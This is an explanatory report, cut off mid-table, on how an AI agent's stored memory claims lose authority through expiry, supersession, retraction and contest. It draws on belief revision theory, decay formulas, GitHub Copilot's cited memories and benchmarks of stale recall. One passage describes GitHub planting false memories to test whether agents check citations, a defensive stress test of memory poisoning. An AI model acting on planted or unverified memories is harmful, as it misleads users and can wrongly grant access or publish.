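# How an AI agent's stored beliefs should expire, be contested and be withdrawn

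## What an agent stores and how a stored claim goes wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as reading files, running tools and sending messages, and using the results to choose the next ones. The agent keeps what it learns during a task in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The prompt lasts only as long as the task, so an agent needs a separate record to build on earlier work. A stored claim is a statement that an agent keeps from one task and can rely on in a later one. The claim's authority is how far the agent may rely on it to answer a question or justify an action without a fresh check. Some stored claims stop deserving their authority over time, and others never deserved it, so an agent needs ways to withdraw it. Courts and scientific journals faced the same problem long before software developers did,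 and logicians have a theory of part of it.

### The memory cycle

An agent can keep claims in its model's weights or in an external store whose entries a person can read and change. The weights are the billions of numbers that training sets and ordinary use leaves unchanged. They hold general knowledge, such as what a cryptographic signature is for, but are poorly suited to facts about recent events. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a fact such as a user's birthday is hard to locate in the weights, that methods for deleting one are immature, and that adding one requires further training. For these reasons, most deployed agents use an external store.

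After a task, or after each turn of a conversation, a language model reviews what happened and saves what seems worth keeping to the external store. In most systems, according to *RecMem* (2026), the entries are summaries, single facts or nodes in a graph. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) separates this extraction from updating, in which the system changes or deletes older entries in light of new ones. When a new task comes in, the system typically turns the request into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. It then finds the entries with the nearest vectors and puts the best few in the prompt. The model acts, and a record of what it did may go back into the store. Write time is when a claim enters the store, and read time is when the system retrieves it for a task.

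Similarity search returns an entry about a signing key because the request mentions a signing key, without checking whether the entry is still true. The model often has only the wording of the entry, without the conversation that produced it. Relying on a wrong entry can also keep the agent from correcting it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores the conclusion that an online service failed. The agent is then less likely to try the service again and discover that the entry is wrong.

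### A release agent and its five claims

Consider an agent that publishes software libraries for a team. Publishers sign a library with a private cryptographic key, so that anyone who downloads it can check who issued it and whether someone has altered it since. The agent has these claims in its store:

| Label | Stored claim | Where the agent got it |
|---|---|---|
| K | Signing key K is valid | The status page of the key server |
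| S | Library L is signed with K | A signature check |
| V | L may be published | Its own conclusion from K and S together; A also supports it |
| A | An outside audit cleared L | The auditor's report |
| F | The team publishes on Fridays | A conversation with the team |

K, S, A and F are source claims, which the agent took from an observation or a report. V is a derived claim, which the agent concluded from other stored claims. The right-hand column is a crude form of provenance, the record of where a claim came from, when, and what the agent derived it from. A justification is a recorded set of claims that together support another claim. V has two justifications: K with S, and A alone. If the agent drops K, S alone doesn't support V, because a signature made with an invalid key proves little, but A still does.

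### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose the agent stored K in March, when it was true, and the team's security staff revoke K in April. In May the stored entry is unchanged. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested a case of this kind with no attacker. Early in a conversation, a remark described Alice as an administrator, but she later had only a viewer's rights. Kwon fed such conversations to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and had an agent decide on access requests from what they stored. When the conversation included the loss of her rights, both products corrected the entry and the agent granted no requests wrongly. When the revocation happened in a session the agent never saw, both products kept an unqualified statement of her promotion, and the agent granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each condition had only four constructed conversations with four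 requests each, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but the tests do show how it can happen. Having the newer evidence is not always enough to prevent the error. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 such conflicts, found that recognising a memory as outdated does not imply acting on the newer belief.

A claim can also be false from the moment the agent writes it. The release agent misreads a log and stores S, though L carries the signature of an older key. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who says a new fascination with parrots has made her reconsider her earlier dislike of them; the extracted entry is that she dislikes parrots. Plans can also lead to false claims. In *AgentMemGate*, Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026) ran 147 conversations in which a user mentions a possible change, such as a move to another city, and then confirms it,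 drops it or leaves it open. Of the plans that never came true, answers drawn from Mem0 before the outcome was known presented 35.2% as the user's current situation, compared with 27.3% for Graphiti, a store organised as a graph with dates. Mem0 still answered 78.9% of the questions at the end of the conversations correctly, because later confirmations had repaired many entries. A test run only at the end misses the earlier period in which the agent would have acted on a false claim.

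These two failures call for different repairs. Releases that relied on K while it was valid were sound, and the record should show that. S was never true, so anything released on the basis of it should be reviewed. The store that Sharma and colleagues designed keeps the old value after a real change, with the dates between which it held, and marks the old value as never valid after a correction. Belief revision theory makes the same distinction formally, between update for a changed world and revision for a mistaken belief about an unchanged one.

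V can go wrong without anyone showing that it is false. Once K is gone, V rests only on A. If the auditors then withdraw their report, V has no support left, but it stays in the store with the same wording, and L may still be fit to publish. In *Eywa*, a design that stores source evidence separately from the beliefs a model derives from it, Joshi (2026) stresses that provenance shows that a source supports a claim, not that the claim is true. Losing a source also doesn't show whether the claim is true.

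The fourth failure happens in storage, when an entry omits a claim's status or scope. Status is whether the claim was made as an assertion, a guess, a rumour or a proposal, and scope is the set of cases it covers. For example, the release agent once suggested Friday as the regular publishing day, and the team lead replied with a question about something else. If the entry then reads "the team publishes on Fridays", it has lost the claim's status as a proposal. If the auditors cleared one version of L for internal use and A records only that they cleared L, the entry has lost the scope. The stored claim may still be true, but the entry no longer shows the limits on what an agent may do with it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines authority by permitted use for this reason. In its example, a calendar tool's output can be used to establish that an hour is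 free, but not to conclude that the user wants to book it.

The four overlap. A plan stored as a fact has lost its status and is also false when written.

### How storage turns proposals and doubts into facts

The most direct evidence that agents lose track of a claim's status comes from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which audited two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version the user agrees. In another the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. In others the user accepts within limits, accepts and later changes the arrangement, or never hears the proposal. The researchers spread the scenarios over histories of 18 sessions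 and replayed these through both agents, each with its own memory software and each on two different language models. They then froze the memory stores and examined the contents. Of the ignored proposals found in the stores, between 86% and 100%, depending on the agent and the model, were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

That percentage counts only the proposals the agents had stored. They stored between 22% and 65% of the ignored proposals, so multiplying the two rates, roughly 19% to 63% of all ignored proposals ended up as facts. When a user had accepted a proposal within limits and the agent had stored it, the limits survived in only 4% to 11% of cases in OpenJarvis, whose memory has no explicit place for scope, compared with 59% to 73% in Hermes. Switching memory on also led the agents to carry out more of the ignored proposals. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the share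 rose by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis; with DeepSeek-Flash, the other model tested, it rose by 6 and 4. The exact figures should be treated with caution because a language model did the grading, and the human check on memory grading covered a different grading model from the one used for these two agents.

A second benchmark found a similar problem at a lower rate. Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one history the user states the claim; in the other it comes only from a tool, an outside document or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some unadopted claims with more authority than their source could give. In the remaining combination, it stored none of them.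 On average, the models stored 17.8% of the unadopted claims with too much authority and 8.2% with their proper limits, and did not store the rest. About two thirds of the unadopted claims that were stored therefore had too much authority.

How often an unadopted claim gains authority depends heavily on the instructions given to the writing model. When Zhan and colleagues required the model to keep the claim, 55.8% of unadopted claims gained authority. When they also required it to preserve who had spoken, how certainly, and with whose endorsement, the figure fell to 9.9%, and the model stored almost as many claims as before. So the models can record a claim's status, but common memory instructions do not make them do it.

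Space is the other constraint, since many systems compress what they store and words of doubt are easy to cut. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether the form of such words affects how well they survive. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims as two notes that expressed the same doubt. One note put the source and the certainty in labelled fields, and the other put them in brackets after the sentence. A model then compressed each note together with seven unrelated ones to a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harsher condition. A reader model that saw only the result judged whether the claim appeared as established, as qualified, or not at all. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30.3% of the trials with labelled fields and 14.4% of those with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, publicly registered his prediction, and found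 nearly the same gap on Haiku, 28.6% against 13.1%.

Labels help, but under these very tight budgets most of the doubt disappeared on the smaller model even with them. Kwon makes no claim about looser budgets, where the difference was small. He also wrote all the claims himself. The labelled form has only one field for the source, which is a problem for stores with contradictory entries. Three of the six claims on which it did worst had sources that disagreed.

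Some stores keep each turn word for word instead of compressing it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon found that one such store preserved a tentative remark that mem0 and LangMem both rewrote as a settled fact. The model that reads the store must still take the hedge into account, and several of the models Kwon tested did not.

How often a stored claim loses its status (its hedge, attribution or limit of scope) depends on the source material. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) labelled memory entries that a model had written from business email and judged 29 of them bad. Only 2 had lost their status. The other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report, and the model concluded that the two work together in logistics. Of 20 bad entries from conversations that Kwon had constructed to contain hearsay, 11 had lost their status.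 (These are shares of the bad entries, although *Explicit, Not Longer* repeats them as shares of all entries.) False extraction is probably the greater risk for an agent that reads mostly documents, while lost status is probably the greater risk for one that works from conversation.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Evidence against a stored claim comes in two kinds, which the philosopher John Pollock distinguished as early as 1970. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) defines both in terms of a prima facie reason, which creates a presumption in favour of a conclusion without proving it. A defeater overturns that presumption. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, while an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between P and Q. For example, an object's looking red is a reason to think it is red. Learning that red lamps are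 shining on it, and that such light can make things look red when they are not, is an undercutting defeater. Someone who learns this should stop concluding that the object is red, but has learned nothing to suggest that it is some other colour.

For the release agent, a notice that the security staff have revoked the key is a rebutting defeater of K. News that the key server's status page has been showing an old copy since February is an undercutting defeater. The key may still be valid, but the agent believed it was because of the page, which would have looked the same whether or not the key was valid.

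An agent with an ordinary memory store can use the first kind of evidence much more easily than the second. The revocation notice mentions K, so a search for K is likely to find it. The news about the status page may not mention K, and the agent can connect the two only if the entry for K records that it came from that page. Losing provenance at write time therefore makes a claim read as more certain than it was and, less obviously, makes a whole class of later evidence against it unusable. Scott Sturgeon has argued that undercutting defeaters work only together with a further belief about what the original belief rests on. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects the argument. Whoever is right about human believers, a program that matches evidence to entries needs a written record of what each claim rests on.

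Pollock counts a conclusion as defeated if an undefeated defeater attacks it, or if it was inferred from something that is itself defeated. He treats each argument for a conclusion separately, so the argument for V from K and S can be defeated while the argument from A remains undefeated.

### Expiry, retraction and other ways to lose authority

An agent may have reason to change how it treats a stored claim because of a defeater, the passing of time, or an objection from someone entitled to object. Expiry is the loss of a claim's authority through time alone, without contrary evidence, as when the agent stops relying on K ninety days after it last checked the key. Supersession replaces a claim with a newer one about the same matter and keeps the old one as history, as when "the team publishes on Thursdays" replaces F. Retraction withdraws a claim as unsupported or wrong without asserting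 its opposite, so an agent can retract V without concluding that L must stay unpublished. Deletion removes the record itself, so nobody can consult the claim or its history afterward. A contest is a challenge that marks a claim as disputed until someone decides the matter, as when a developer objects that the audit behind A examined the wrong version of L. An appeal asks for review of a decision already made, as when the developer loses that argument and takes it to the head of security.

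## Expiry: how long a claim may be relied on without a check

The release agent may never learn that the security staff have revoked key K. It can limit the damage by giving its belief that K is valid a lifetime, after which it checks the key server again before publishing anything. The right lifetime depends on how often keys of this kind stop being valid, how much effort a check takes, and how much harm a mistake would do.

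### A rule for re-checking

Early planning programs assumed that a fact stays true until something makes it false, so a program could drop a fact only by predicting the event that ended it. Dean and Kanazawa observed in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (1989) that such events are often impossible to predict. A commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure it will be gone on his next ride, but he probably cannot predict when it will go or why. Dean and Kanazawa therefore gave each kind of fact a survivor function, the probability that the fact still holds after a given time. In their example, the chance that a truck is still waiting at a loading dock drops by 5% every 15 minutes.

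The simplest survivor function assumes that a fact changes at a constant rate r per day. The chance that it has not changed after t days is then exp(−rt), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The half-life, the time at which this chance reaches one half, is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. A key with a half-life of 180 days has r = 0.00385, so it has a roughly 0.4% chance of changing each day.

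Suppose that a check costs c, and that acting on a claim that has stopped being true costs E, in the same units. An agent that skips the check t days after the last one faces an expected loss of (1 − exp(−rt))E. It should check once that loss exceeds c, which happens when t passes

t = −ln(1 − c/E) / r.

For K, let c = 1 for a check. If the loss E from publishing with a revoked key is 20, the lifetime is about 13 days, and if E is 100, it is 2.6 days. When c is small compared with E, the formula is close to c/(rE), so doubling either the rate of change r or the loss E roughly halves the lifetime. If c equals E, the agent should never check.

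K therefore has no single lifetime. A two-week-old check is recent enough for answering a colleague's idle question about the key, but too old for a release. An agent does better to store the date of the last check and an estimate of r, then calculate the lifetime when it reads the claim and knows what is at stake. The lifetime also depends on the number of uses. If ten releases this afternoon all depend on K, one check protects all ten, so E rises from 20 to 200 and the lifetime shrinks to 1.3 days.

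Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, used the same formula for copies of web pages and tested its assumption of a constant rate by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted exponential curve. Signing keys may behave differently. Under a constant rate, a key that has lasted five years is no more likely to fail tomorrow than one issued last week, which is wrong for a team that replaces its keys every January. Where the agent knows an end date, it should store that date and use the formula only for changes it cannot foresee.

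### What remains of an expired claim

K expires on day 13, when the key still has a 95% chance of being valid. The agent stops relying on K then because a 5% risk of losing 20 is no longer worth taking when a check costs 1. With the higher cost of error, K expires when the key still has a 99% chance of being valid. An agent that wrote "K is invalid" into its store at expiry would be wrong 95% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second.

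Some facts change and then change back, which is another reason not to treat an expired claim as false over longer periods. The expression exp(−rt) leaves this out, because it gives only the chance that a fact has not changed. Suppose that whenever the team reconsiders its publishing day, it picks one of the five weekdays at random. The chance that F, the claim that the team publishes on Fridays, is true after t days is then 0.2 + 0.8 exp(−rt). This falls from 1 towards 0.2, the prior probability that the agent would have given F before anyone told it anything. As an observation ages, the agent's estimate gradually returns to the prior. K is a special case because a revoked key stays revoked. The chance that this particular key is valid falls towards zero, but only because very few very old keys are still valid.

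*Temporal Reasoning About Uncertain Worlds* (2013) uses the example of a gun that someone saw being loaded. Evidence that the gun is loaded fades over a month to a strength of [0,0], meaning no support either way, and evidence that it is unloaded fades to the same value.

Some agent software gets this wrong, or at least is easy to misread. In *Springdrift* (2026), a fact's confidence halves every 30 days by default, so a fact stored at 0.9 falls to 0.45 after a month and 0.11 after three. If confidence is read as a probability, 0.45 for K means the key is more likely invalid than valid, even though no one has reported a problem with it. *Springdrift* does apply the decay at read time without overwriting the stored confidence, which is worth copying because it preserves the original record.

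For the release agent, then, the expiry of K only suspends V's justification from K and S until someone checks the key.

### Setting a rate for each kind of fact

K, S and F should not expire on the same schedule. S records that a particular file carries a particular signature. If S was right when the agent wrote it, it stays right for that file. A new build of L needs its own signature check, and the result is a new claim. F may hold for years, and K falls somewhere between S and F.

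Dean and Kanazawa proposed learning such differences from experience. Their system periodically checks whether a state still holds and records how long each instance lasted. With n recorded instances, the survivor curve starts at 1 and drops by 1/n at each recorded duration. If the durations fall into clusters, the program has probably grouped two kinds of fact together. The release agent could keep a similar log of its re-checks. For example, seven revocations in 1,800 days of watching keys would give r = 0.0039, close to the rate used above.

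A conclusion that depends on several premises ages faster than any one of them if they can all change. The first justification for V needs both K and S to hold, so if the two change independently, their chances of still holding multiply and their rates of change add. If S is fixed, this justification ages exactly as K does. The agent may rely on V for too long if it stores V as a new entry with a new date. For example, if it concludes V from K on day 12 and gives V its own 13-day lifetime, it will rely on V until day 25, although K expired on day 13. A derived claim should take the dates on which its premises were checked, not the date on which the agent drew the conclusion.

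*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts personal facts into eleven categories, with half-lives ranging from 4 days for logistics, such as a flight time, to 19 days for identity and close relationships. Deadlines become more prominent as the date approaches and expire once it has passed. The half-lives are hand-set numbers for ranking entries in a search. They cannot be the rates at which the facts change, because "Works at Google" is an example from the 19-day group and few people change employer every few weeks.

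The evidence that categories help is mixed. In one version of the system, removing category-specific decay lowered the pass rate on Mullick and Tüzün's own benchmark from 73% to 66% and doubled the rate of stale results from 8% to 16%. In a second, pre-registered comparison, they removed everything that depended on categories but kept replacement of old values, expiry by event date, and marks for retracted claims. The pass rate changed by less than two percentage points, which is within chance. The share of answers containing unsupported statements doubled from 12.0% to 24.2%, but this increase was not replicated on BEAM, a benchmark built by other researchers. *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) estimated how perishable each individual memory is. Its system beat Mem0 by 2.66 points on a test about events, but the gains narrowed with stronger language models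 and turned into losses on tasks that require consolidating facts. On this evidence, an agent builder should make sure that event dates and replacements are handled correctly before working on fine differences between half-lives.

An agent can also refresh claims in the background, before it needs them, but it must then divide a limited number of checks among them. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out the best schedule for five items that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five checks a day in total. To keep as much as possible up to date on average, the first four items should get 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 checks a day, and the fifth should get none. A check on the fifth item would keep it accurate for only a few hours, and the same check does more good elsewhere. This schedule determines which copies are worth maintaining, so it doesn't contradict the expiry rule that fast-changing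 facts need fresher checks. If the agent needs to know who is on call this hour, it should look that up at the moment of use instead of trying to keep a copy fresh.

### Decay as a way of ranking and forgetting

Many memory systems use a formula like exp(−rt) to choose which memories to retrieve, rather than to decide when a claim expires. The best-known early case is Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town whose characters retrieved memories by a mixture of relevance, importance and recency. The recency score fell exponentially with the time since a character had last retrieved the memory. This helped bring the right few memories into the prompt, so it made sense for a memory of yesterday's breakfast to rank lower over time.

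*FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate formula. A memory's strength starts at some value v and falls to v · exp(−λt^β) after t days. β is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer, and λ is smaller for more important memories. Importance combines relevance to the recent conversation, frequency of access and recency. A memory of zero importance has a half-life of about 11 days in the long-term layer and 5 days in the short-term layer. Each retrieval moves a memory's strength some way back towards 1, and the system removes memories that become too weak or lie unused too long. In a simulated month of use, FadeMem kept 82.1% of the critical facts with 55% of the storage, while Mem0 kept 78.4% with 100% of it.

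Those are good results for a system meant to save space. But λ depends on how interesting a memory is to the agent, whereas r depends on how often the world changes, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The release agent consults K at every release, so K would be important, frequently accessed and strong even if nobody had checked the key server for a long time. Recency scores can also give the wrong answer about the past. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that preferring recent memories does not establish when a fact was true, and that a store needs the fact's period of validity as well as its date of entry to do so.

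Mullick and Tüzün prove a related limit on any method that scores entries only by their age and their similarity to the question. They construct two histories in which the entries have the same ages and similarities, but different entries are current because of replacements that the score doesn't reflect. The method must rank the entries the same way in both histories, so it gets at least one of them wrong, however it is tuned.

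### GitHub Copilot checks before it uses

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, separates the two jobs fairly cleanly in its memory. Each stored fact about a code repository cites the lines of code that support it. According to GitHub's documentation, when Copilot finds a relevant fact, it checks those citations against the current branch and uses the fact only if they still support it. This is a good arrangement under the expiry rule. Reading a few lines of code takes very little time, so c/E and the lifetime are both close to zero, and the agent might as well check every time.

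According to GitHub's engineers, the system puts recent memories for the repository into the prompt and tells the agent to verify each one before applying it. If the code contradicts a memory, or a citation points to lines that do not exist, the instructions encourage the agent to store a corrected version. If the citations are accurate and the memory is useful, the agent stores it again, which refreshes its date. In the current version, according to VS Code's documentation, an agent can upvote a memory it has verified instead of storing a duplicate, and downvote one that is out of date. If a user asks the agent to forget a cloud memory, the agent only downvotes it. To delete it permanently, the user has to go to the settings page.

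Copilot's memories also have a time limit. When GitHub opened the feature to paying users in January 2026, it announced that memories expire after 28 days. The documentation now specifies automatic deletion after 28 days without use, and the timer may reset whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry. In this report's terms, this is deletion based on disuse. It removes unused entries from the store, while Copilot uses the citation check to decide whether it may rely on a fact now.

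GitHub tested the design by planting false memories that contradicted the code, with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent places. It reports that the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories in all cases, but does not say how many cases there were. The test was fairly easy, since a citation to a nonexistent place is easy to detect. GitHub also compared Copilot with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes to the code) with memory and 83% without it. Feedback on code-review comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% without it. On past pull requests, memory raised the precision of code review by 3% and its recall by 4%. These comparisons show that the memory as a whole is useful, but they do not isolate the effect of the citation checks, let alone that of the 28-day figure.

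The method also requires a citation that the agent can check. A user's preferences may rest only on a quotation from an old conversation, so for these Copilot uses what GitHub calls its "best judgment". Most of the release agent's claims are at least as hard to check. For example, the agent cannot tell from any line of code whether the security staff have revoked K.

### Expiry dates on web certificates

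Web security has used expiry dates on stored claims for decades. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate in which an issuer vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain name. The issuer checked this once, and the browser relies on the certificate until it expires or the browser learns that the issuer has revoked it.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, passed *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cuts the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 in steps. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five issuers abstained. DigiCert, one of the issuers, lists the steps as 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. Some issuers are moving earlier. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes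 Coming Feb 2027* (2026) sets a default of 64 days from 10 February 2027, down from 90, and its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) sets 45 days from 16 February 2028.

The ballot also shortens the period in which an issuer may reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. This solves the problem of a conclusion that has a fresh date but rests on old evidence, since without a limit an issuer could keep writing new certificates based on one old check. The limit is falling from 398 days to 10, and in July 2026 the CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed that it stood at 200. A browser today may therefore be relying on a check up to 400 days old, made up to 200 days before the certificate was written and relied on for up to 200 days after. In 2029 the maximum will be 57 days. Let's Encrypt plans to cut its own reuse period to seven hours in 2028.

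According to the ballot, revoking bad certificates is no substitute for expiry because revocation depends on too many parties. Someone has to notice the problem, the issuer has to act on time, and the browser has to reach a status service that may be slow or overloaded. An expiry date only requires the browser to check the date. In the expiry rule, r should therefore count only the changes that nobody reports to the agent. If notices of revocation reached the release agent promptly in 90% of cases, the rate of unreported changes would be a tenth of the original, and the 13-day lifetime for K could grow to about 133 days. If notices never arrive, as in Kwon's tests in which the revocation happened in a session the agent never saw, expiry is the only protection. Revocation hardly matters when a certificate's lifetime is short enough, and CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* make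 the pointer to a revocation list optional for short-lived certificates.

The numbers come more from the calendar than from measurement. In *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, the proposer explains 47 days as a 31-day month, plus half of a 30-day month, plus one day of slack. The 100 and 200 days come from similar sums for a quarter and a half-year. The effort of checking also plays a part. Let's Encrypt advises its users to automate renewal, after which a check takes very little effort. Less effort means a lower c and therefore a shorter lifetime, which is the direction the industry has moved.

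### Credit files and sunset clauses

The law sometimes restricts the use of old claims that everyone accepts as true. Section 605 of the US Fair Credit Reporting Act bars credit bureaus from reporting most adverse items, such as unpaid debts, after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. (A person who thinks an item is wrong can dispute it at any age.) It is still true after seven years that the borrower defaulted, but Congress limited how long the default can count against him.

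The Act also lifts its limits for large loans, large life insurance policies and well-paid jobs. Higher stakes therefore lengthen a claim's lifetime, the opposite of their effect under the expiry rule. This is because the rule protects whoever relies on a claim from error, while the Act mainly protects the person the claim describes and makes an exception when the lender has a lot to lose. An agent that stores facts about people may need both kinds of limit, and it cannot derive the kind that protects those people from the rate at which facts change.

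A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, enacted in 1994 for ten years, ended in 2004 because Congress did not extend it. Opponents did not have to prove that the ban had failed, because its supporters needed a new vote to keep it. An expiry date on a stored claim likewise shifts the burden from those who doubt the claim to those who want to keep using it. But a legislature can renew a law without examining how it has worked, and an agent can renew a claim without checking it.

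### Old truths, fresh errors and renewal by use

The rule expires claims by age, which is only loosely connected with truth. Most claims that expire under it are still true, as the 95% for K shows. This does little harm if the agent keeps the record and can check it again, but deleting the record can do more. If a store deleted records after 28 days, it would lose a procedure for recovering a lost key, which the team needs once a year, eleven months before anyone wanted it. The loss is worst where a new check is difficult or impossible, for instance because the engineer who explained the procedure has left.

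Expiry by age also doesn't protect against claims that were false from the start, because the rule assumes that each claim was true when the agent recorded it. If the agent recorded a claim correctly only with probability p, the chance that it is true after t days is roughly p · exp(−rt). With c = 1 and E = 20, the agent should accept a risk of no more than 5%, so a claim with p = 0.9 needs a check before its first use. A score based on recency would rank an abandoned plan of the kind that Sharma and colleagues studied near the top just after the software had wrongly recorded it as a fact.

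Renewal by use is the most serious of these faults, because it can keep a false claim in use indefinitely. In FadeMem, retrieving a memory strengthens it without testing whether it is true. *Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory framework that runs in a web browser, has an operation that raises a fact's confidence when the agent has "seen or validated" it again, which treats seeing a fact as equivalent to validating it. An error that the agent retrieves often will gain strength, rank higher and come up more often still. By contrast, *PreSIST* (2026) describes a version of the filters that robots use to judge whether an object is still where they last saw it. In this version, the belief decays according to a survival function and otherwise changes only when the robot's sensors make a new detection, so consulting the belief does not strengthen it.

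Copilot's timer is closer to the robot's filter because a reset requires successful validation as well as use. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as validation. Suppose the release agent searches its own records to confirm K and finds that it published a library with K last week without trouble. That release relied on the stored claim, so it is no evidence that the key is still valid. Reloading a status page that has been showing an old copy since February does not help either. To reset the timer, the agent needs an observation that would have come out differently if the security staff had revoked the key.

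## Noticing that newer evidence has replaced a stored claim

Expiry covers changes that never reach the agent. Many others arrive in a message or a tool's output, and the agent then has to notice that the new evidence bears on something it already stored. Suppose the team lead writes that publishing has moved to Thursdays. The new claim should replace F, the Friday claim, at once. Many memory systems instead keep both entries, and the agent may act on either.

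### Why similarity search returns outdated claims

A question about the current state of something does not contain the answer, so it doesn't match the current entry any better than an outdated one. "On which day does the team publish?" matches the Friday entry about as well as the Thursday one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this with 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Murshed stored every version of each fact and asked for the latest. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, vector search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions, and keyword search for 59.2%.

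Similarity is no better at detecting a change at write time. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared stored statements with restatements and contradictions of them. Contradictions had an average similarity score of 0.812 and restatements 0.800, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does, so no similarity threshold reliably separates a new value from a repetition of the old one. This explanation is convincing even though the sample was small (22 contradictions and 32 restatements) and Yadav sells a memory product built on another method.

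Dates can help a system rank the current version of a claim first. When Murshed put the more recent of the two best matches at the top, the first result was current for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%. But the prompt usually still included the old version, because the top five results contained both versions for 97.4% of questions. One of the two models that answered from these results did worse than with the original order.

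Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of an obsolete statement on accuracy. They gave models four statements, always including the latest version of the fact in question, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% with Qwen3-14B, both small models. The updates were invented, so the obsolete statement often matched general knowledge (Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*) while the update contradicted it (Thomas Kyd did). Part of the drop may therefore come from the models' prior knowledge.

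A store can avoid this by taking the old version out of ordinary retrieval, but it must first detect that two statements are versions of the same fact. In Murshed's tests, a rule that matched statements by the subject's exact name returned the current version for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9%. A matcher that compared letter patterns reached 71.4%.

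Matching too loosely also makes an agent discard claims it should keep. In *TASK Memory* (2026), one rule replaced older entries whenever a new one had the same subject. It wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a collection with several facts about each subject. Under such a rule, the release agent would drop "K is valid" when it learned who looks after K.

### Changes that nobody states

All of these methods assume that the new statement is about the same fact as the old one. In an example from *STALE*, a user says she enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later says she broke her leg playing basketball. The second remark does not mention cycling, but an assistant planning her commute should no longer suggest it. *STALE* calls this an implicit conflict, in which a later observation makes an earlier belief untenable without anyone saying that the belief is out of date.

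The benchmark has 200 scenarios of each of two types. In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same attribute, as when someone who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In a propagated conflict, the new remark reports a change in one attribute that undermines another, as the broken leg undermines the commute. The release agent would face a propagated conflict if a developer reported a stolen laptop that held the private part of key K. A search for K would not find the developer's report. Unless a recorded dependency linked K to the laptop, the agent would have to infer the connection.

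Each scenario is hidden in a history of 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens (word fragments) and comes with three questions, for 1,200 questions in all. The first tests whether the assistant recognizes the change, such as by asking whether the user still commutes by bicycle. The second assumes the old belief is still true, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that the assistant can answer well only if it applies the new information without being reminded.

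In spring 2026 the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. In August, *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) reported results for Claude Sonnet 5 with retrieval alone and with retrieval plus an audit of its draft answers. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. CUPMem is a prototype memory that the *STALE* researchers built, and LightMem was the best of the five existing memory systems they tested.

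| System | Date (2026) | Direct: recognise | Direct: resist | Direct: apply | Propagated: recognise | Propagated: resist | Propagated: apply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Spring | 35.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Spring | 76.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spring | 92.0 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
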